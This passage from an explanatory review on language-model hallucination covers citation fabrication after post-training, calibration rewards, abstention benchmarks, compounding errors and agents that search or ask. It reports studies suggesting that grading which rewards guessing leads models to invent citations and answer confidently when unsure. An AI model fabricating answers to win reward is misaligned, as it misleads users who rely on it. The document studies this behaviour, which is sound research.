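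Across twelve versions of the models, fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Part of this was specific to citations, since asking for an equally long answer had a smaller effect. But the predicted concentration in the most tempting group of questions did not appear, even after Naboulsi added three models to increase the study's statistical power.

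Naboulsi's conclusion about the incentive explanation is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models follow instructions better, so they may invent citations just because someone asked for them. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and observing the effect. The study also used a language model to check the citations, and only one person validated the model's judgements.

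Mehul Damani and colleagues did change the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They trained models by reinforcement learning to give both an answer and a confidence $q$, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{right}\} - \big(q - \mathbf{1}\{\text{right}\}\big)^2$$

If an answer is right with probability $p$, the expected penalty is smallest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, where the penalty is $p(1-p)$. The expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The model can therefore maximize its reward without trading accuracy for honest confidence. Damani and colleagues reported much better calibration without a loss of accuracy, including on tasks outside the training data, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. This is better evidence that rewards affect calibration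 than a comparison of existing models. However, their models still answered every time, so someone has to choose a confidence threshold below which answers are withheld.

### Counting errors and refusals together

A model that abstains when unsure also withholds some correct answers. Suppose it has a 70% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. If it answers only when that chance is at least 75%, it declines them all, which prevents about 30 errors but withholds about 70 right answers. This may be sensible for questions about drug doses, but it is too strict for a pub quiz. The error rate alone would make the model look perfect, and the abstention rate alone would not show whether the refusals were justified.

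OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025) gives results for two small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but GPT-5-thinking-mini made 49 fewer errors per 100 questions and gave only two fewer right answers. The two models differ in many ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of training a model to abstain. It does show that a model can avoid many errors while giving only slightly fewer right answers. Still, GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered. With a penalty of just 1 point for each error, it would have scored −4 per 100 questions, below the 0 it would have scored by declining them all.

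AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Live in the Future, a secondary source, reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy recorded on the test at the time, 57%, and a "hallucination rate" of 86%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, so GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all questions and abstained or answered only partly on about 6%. A model that got 95% of the questions right and the other 5% wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%, although it made far fewer errors.

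More capable models are not necessarily better at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Polina Kirichenko and three co-authors, tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training emphasizes. Reasoning training commonly rewards a correct final answer, so the result fits the incentive argument, but it does not prove that the reward caused the decline.

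Instructions can make models abstain more often, but the effect varies. A carefully written prompt increased abstention in *AbstentionBench* but did not solve the problem. In Naboulsi's study, the open models almost never abstained, even when the prompt allowed it. Naboulsi contrasts this with another 2026 study, in which prompts that discouraged invalid shortcuts and permitted abstention raised frontier models' abstention rate on science problems from 0% to 27.3%.

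How researchers count abstentions also affects how well detectors appear to work. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that "I don't know" should not count as a hallucination, because the reader can already see the doubt. When they re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models, the detection methods flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors. If abstentions count as hallucinations, a detector can therefore score well by flagging answers that users already know to doubt.

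Kim and colleagues also divide confident errors by whether rewording the question, or changing the instructions or sampling settings, ever produces the right answer. If it does, the model has the knowledge but uses it inconsistently, and simple changes to the prompt often help. If nothing works, the model probably needs outside information. Kim and colleagues call these persistent errors "confabulations", but Farquhar and colleagues use that word for wrong answers that vary between samples.

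The study's category of expressed uncertainty includes questions that the model first answered confidently but wrongly, provided that no version of the question produced the right answer and one version produced "I don't know". Some of the cases that detectors flagged may therefore have been errors that a user would want to catch.

### When one error leads to another

A language model bases each sentence of a long answer partly on the sentences it has already written. It may be uncertain about an early guess, but can then assign high probability to later statements that follow from it. Suppose a model names a scientist's university with 60% confidence, then writes ten details that depend on that choice, with 99% confidence in each if the university is right. Its average confidence over the 11 statements is about 95%, but the chance that all of them are right is about 54%.

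*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measures how errors build up in three families of open models. The table gives estimates for the Qwen3 family on LongFact++, a test of long factual answers. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model size (parameters) | Claims unsupported at the start | Relative increase by the end | Unsupported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 72% |
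| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | 57% |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | 42% |
| 14 billion | 19% | 82% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 28% |

The table doesn't support Chakrabarti's broad conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. The relative increase in errors is larger for bigger models partly because they start with so few, and the largest model still has the lowest error rate at the end. The conclusion has better support on WildHallucinations, a test about subjects from real conversations with chatbots. There the estimates imply that the largest model starts with fewer errors than the smallest (45% against 89%) but loses most of this advantage by the end (about 85% against 92%).

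Later claims may also be harder, since a writer tends to begin with the best-known facts. Chakrabarti therefore compared neighbouring claims within answers that contained both true and false ones. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio rose to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model, although unsupported claims became less likely in both cases as models grew.

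To explain why a model's own uncertainty misses these follow-on errors, Chakrabarti compares its next-token probabilities $p_M$ with those of a stronger model, $p_O$. Let $\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$ for each possible token $x$. (This $\delta$ is unrelated to the one in the hallucination bound.) The average squared difference splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \mathrm{KL}(p_M \,\|\, p_O)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

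Suppose the smaller model gives two names 50% each, and the stronger one gives them 90% and 10%. Over the smaller model's draws, the square of the average gap between the two models' natural-log probabilities is 0.26, and the variance of the gap is 1.21. Most of the risk therefore comes from which name the smaller model happens to draw. Computing the variance requires the stronger model's probability for every candidate name, as well as the smaller model's.

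After the first fabrication in an answer, the smaller model's entropy halved within one token, while its gap from the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower on fabrications that directly followed another than on the first one, and these were almost four times as common. Using the stronger model to reduce the variance during generation cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. This result supports the explanation, but the method requires running the stronger model alongside the smaller one, and a user who has the stronger model might use it instead.

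### Systems that can look things up or ask

Errors also build up in the same way when a language model works as an agent, acting through tools over many steps. If each of 20 steps has an independent 98% chance of success, the whole task succeeds 67% of the time. The figure may be lower if one mistake makes others more likely, or higher if the agent detects a failure, such as a program that doesn't run, and corrects it. Chakrabarti's results concern written answers, so they do not show which effect is stronger for agents.

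An agent can also take other actions besides answering or abstaining, such as searching for information. Under the scoring rule with a penalty of 3, suppose a search deducts 0.1 points and makes the answer 95% likely to be right. At 70% confidence, answering immediately has an expected score of −0.2 and abstaining scores 0, but searching first has an expected score of $0.95 - 3 \times 0.05 - 0.1 = 0.70$. At 98% confidence, answering immediately has an expected score of 0.92, and a search that raised the chance of being right to 99% would lower it to 0.86. The agent therefore needs to estimate how much a search would help as well as how likely it is to be right already.

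Kalai and colleagues note that even when a model can search for information, right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing conclusive. Naboulsi cites hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools that search a database of cases before answering.

Some uncertainty comes from the request itself. Kalai and colleagues describe a user who asks about phones and means landlines, while the model answers about mobile phones. Their theory doesn't cover this kind of error, because no one could detect it from the question and answer alone. The ambiguity counts as aleatoric uncertainty for a model that must answer at once, but an agent that can ask which kind of phone the user means can remove it with one question.

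The 2025 position paper that calls for reassessing uncertainty quantification argues for this reason that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too narrow for agents. It proposes studying the uncertainty that comes from underspecified requests, teaching models to reduce uncertainty by asking follow-up questions, and finding ways to express doubt in words that are more informative than a single number. Testing these proposals would require different benchmarks from those that reward guessing, because a benchmark that supplies a complete question and marks one final answer cannot give credit for a useful follow-up question. The tests would also have to account for excessive questions, which would make an agent as tiresome to use as constant refusals would.
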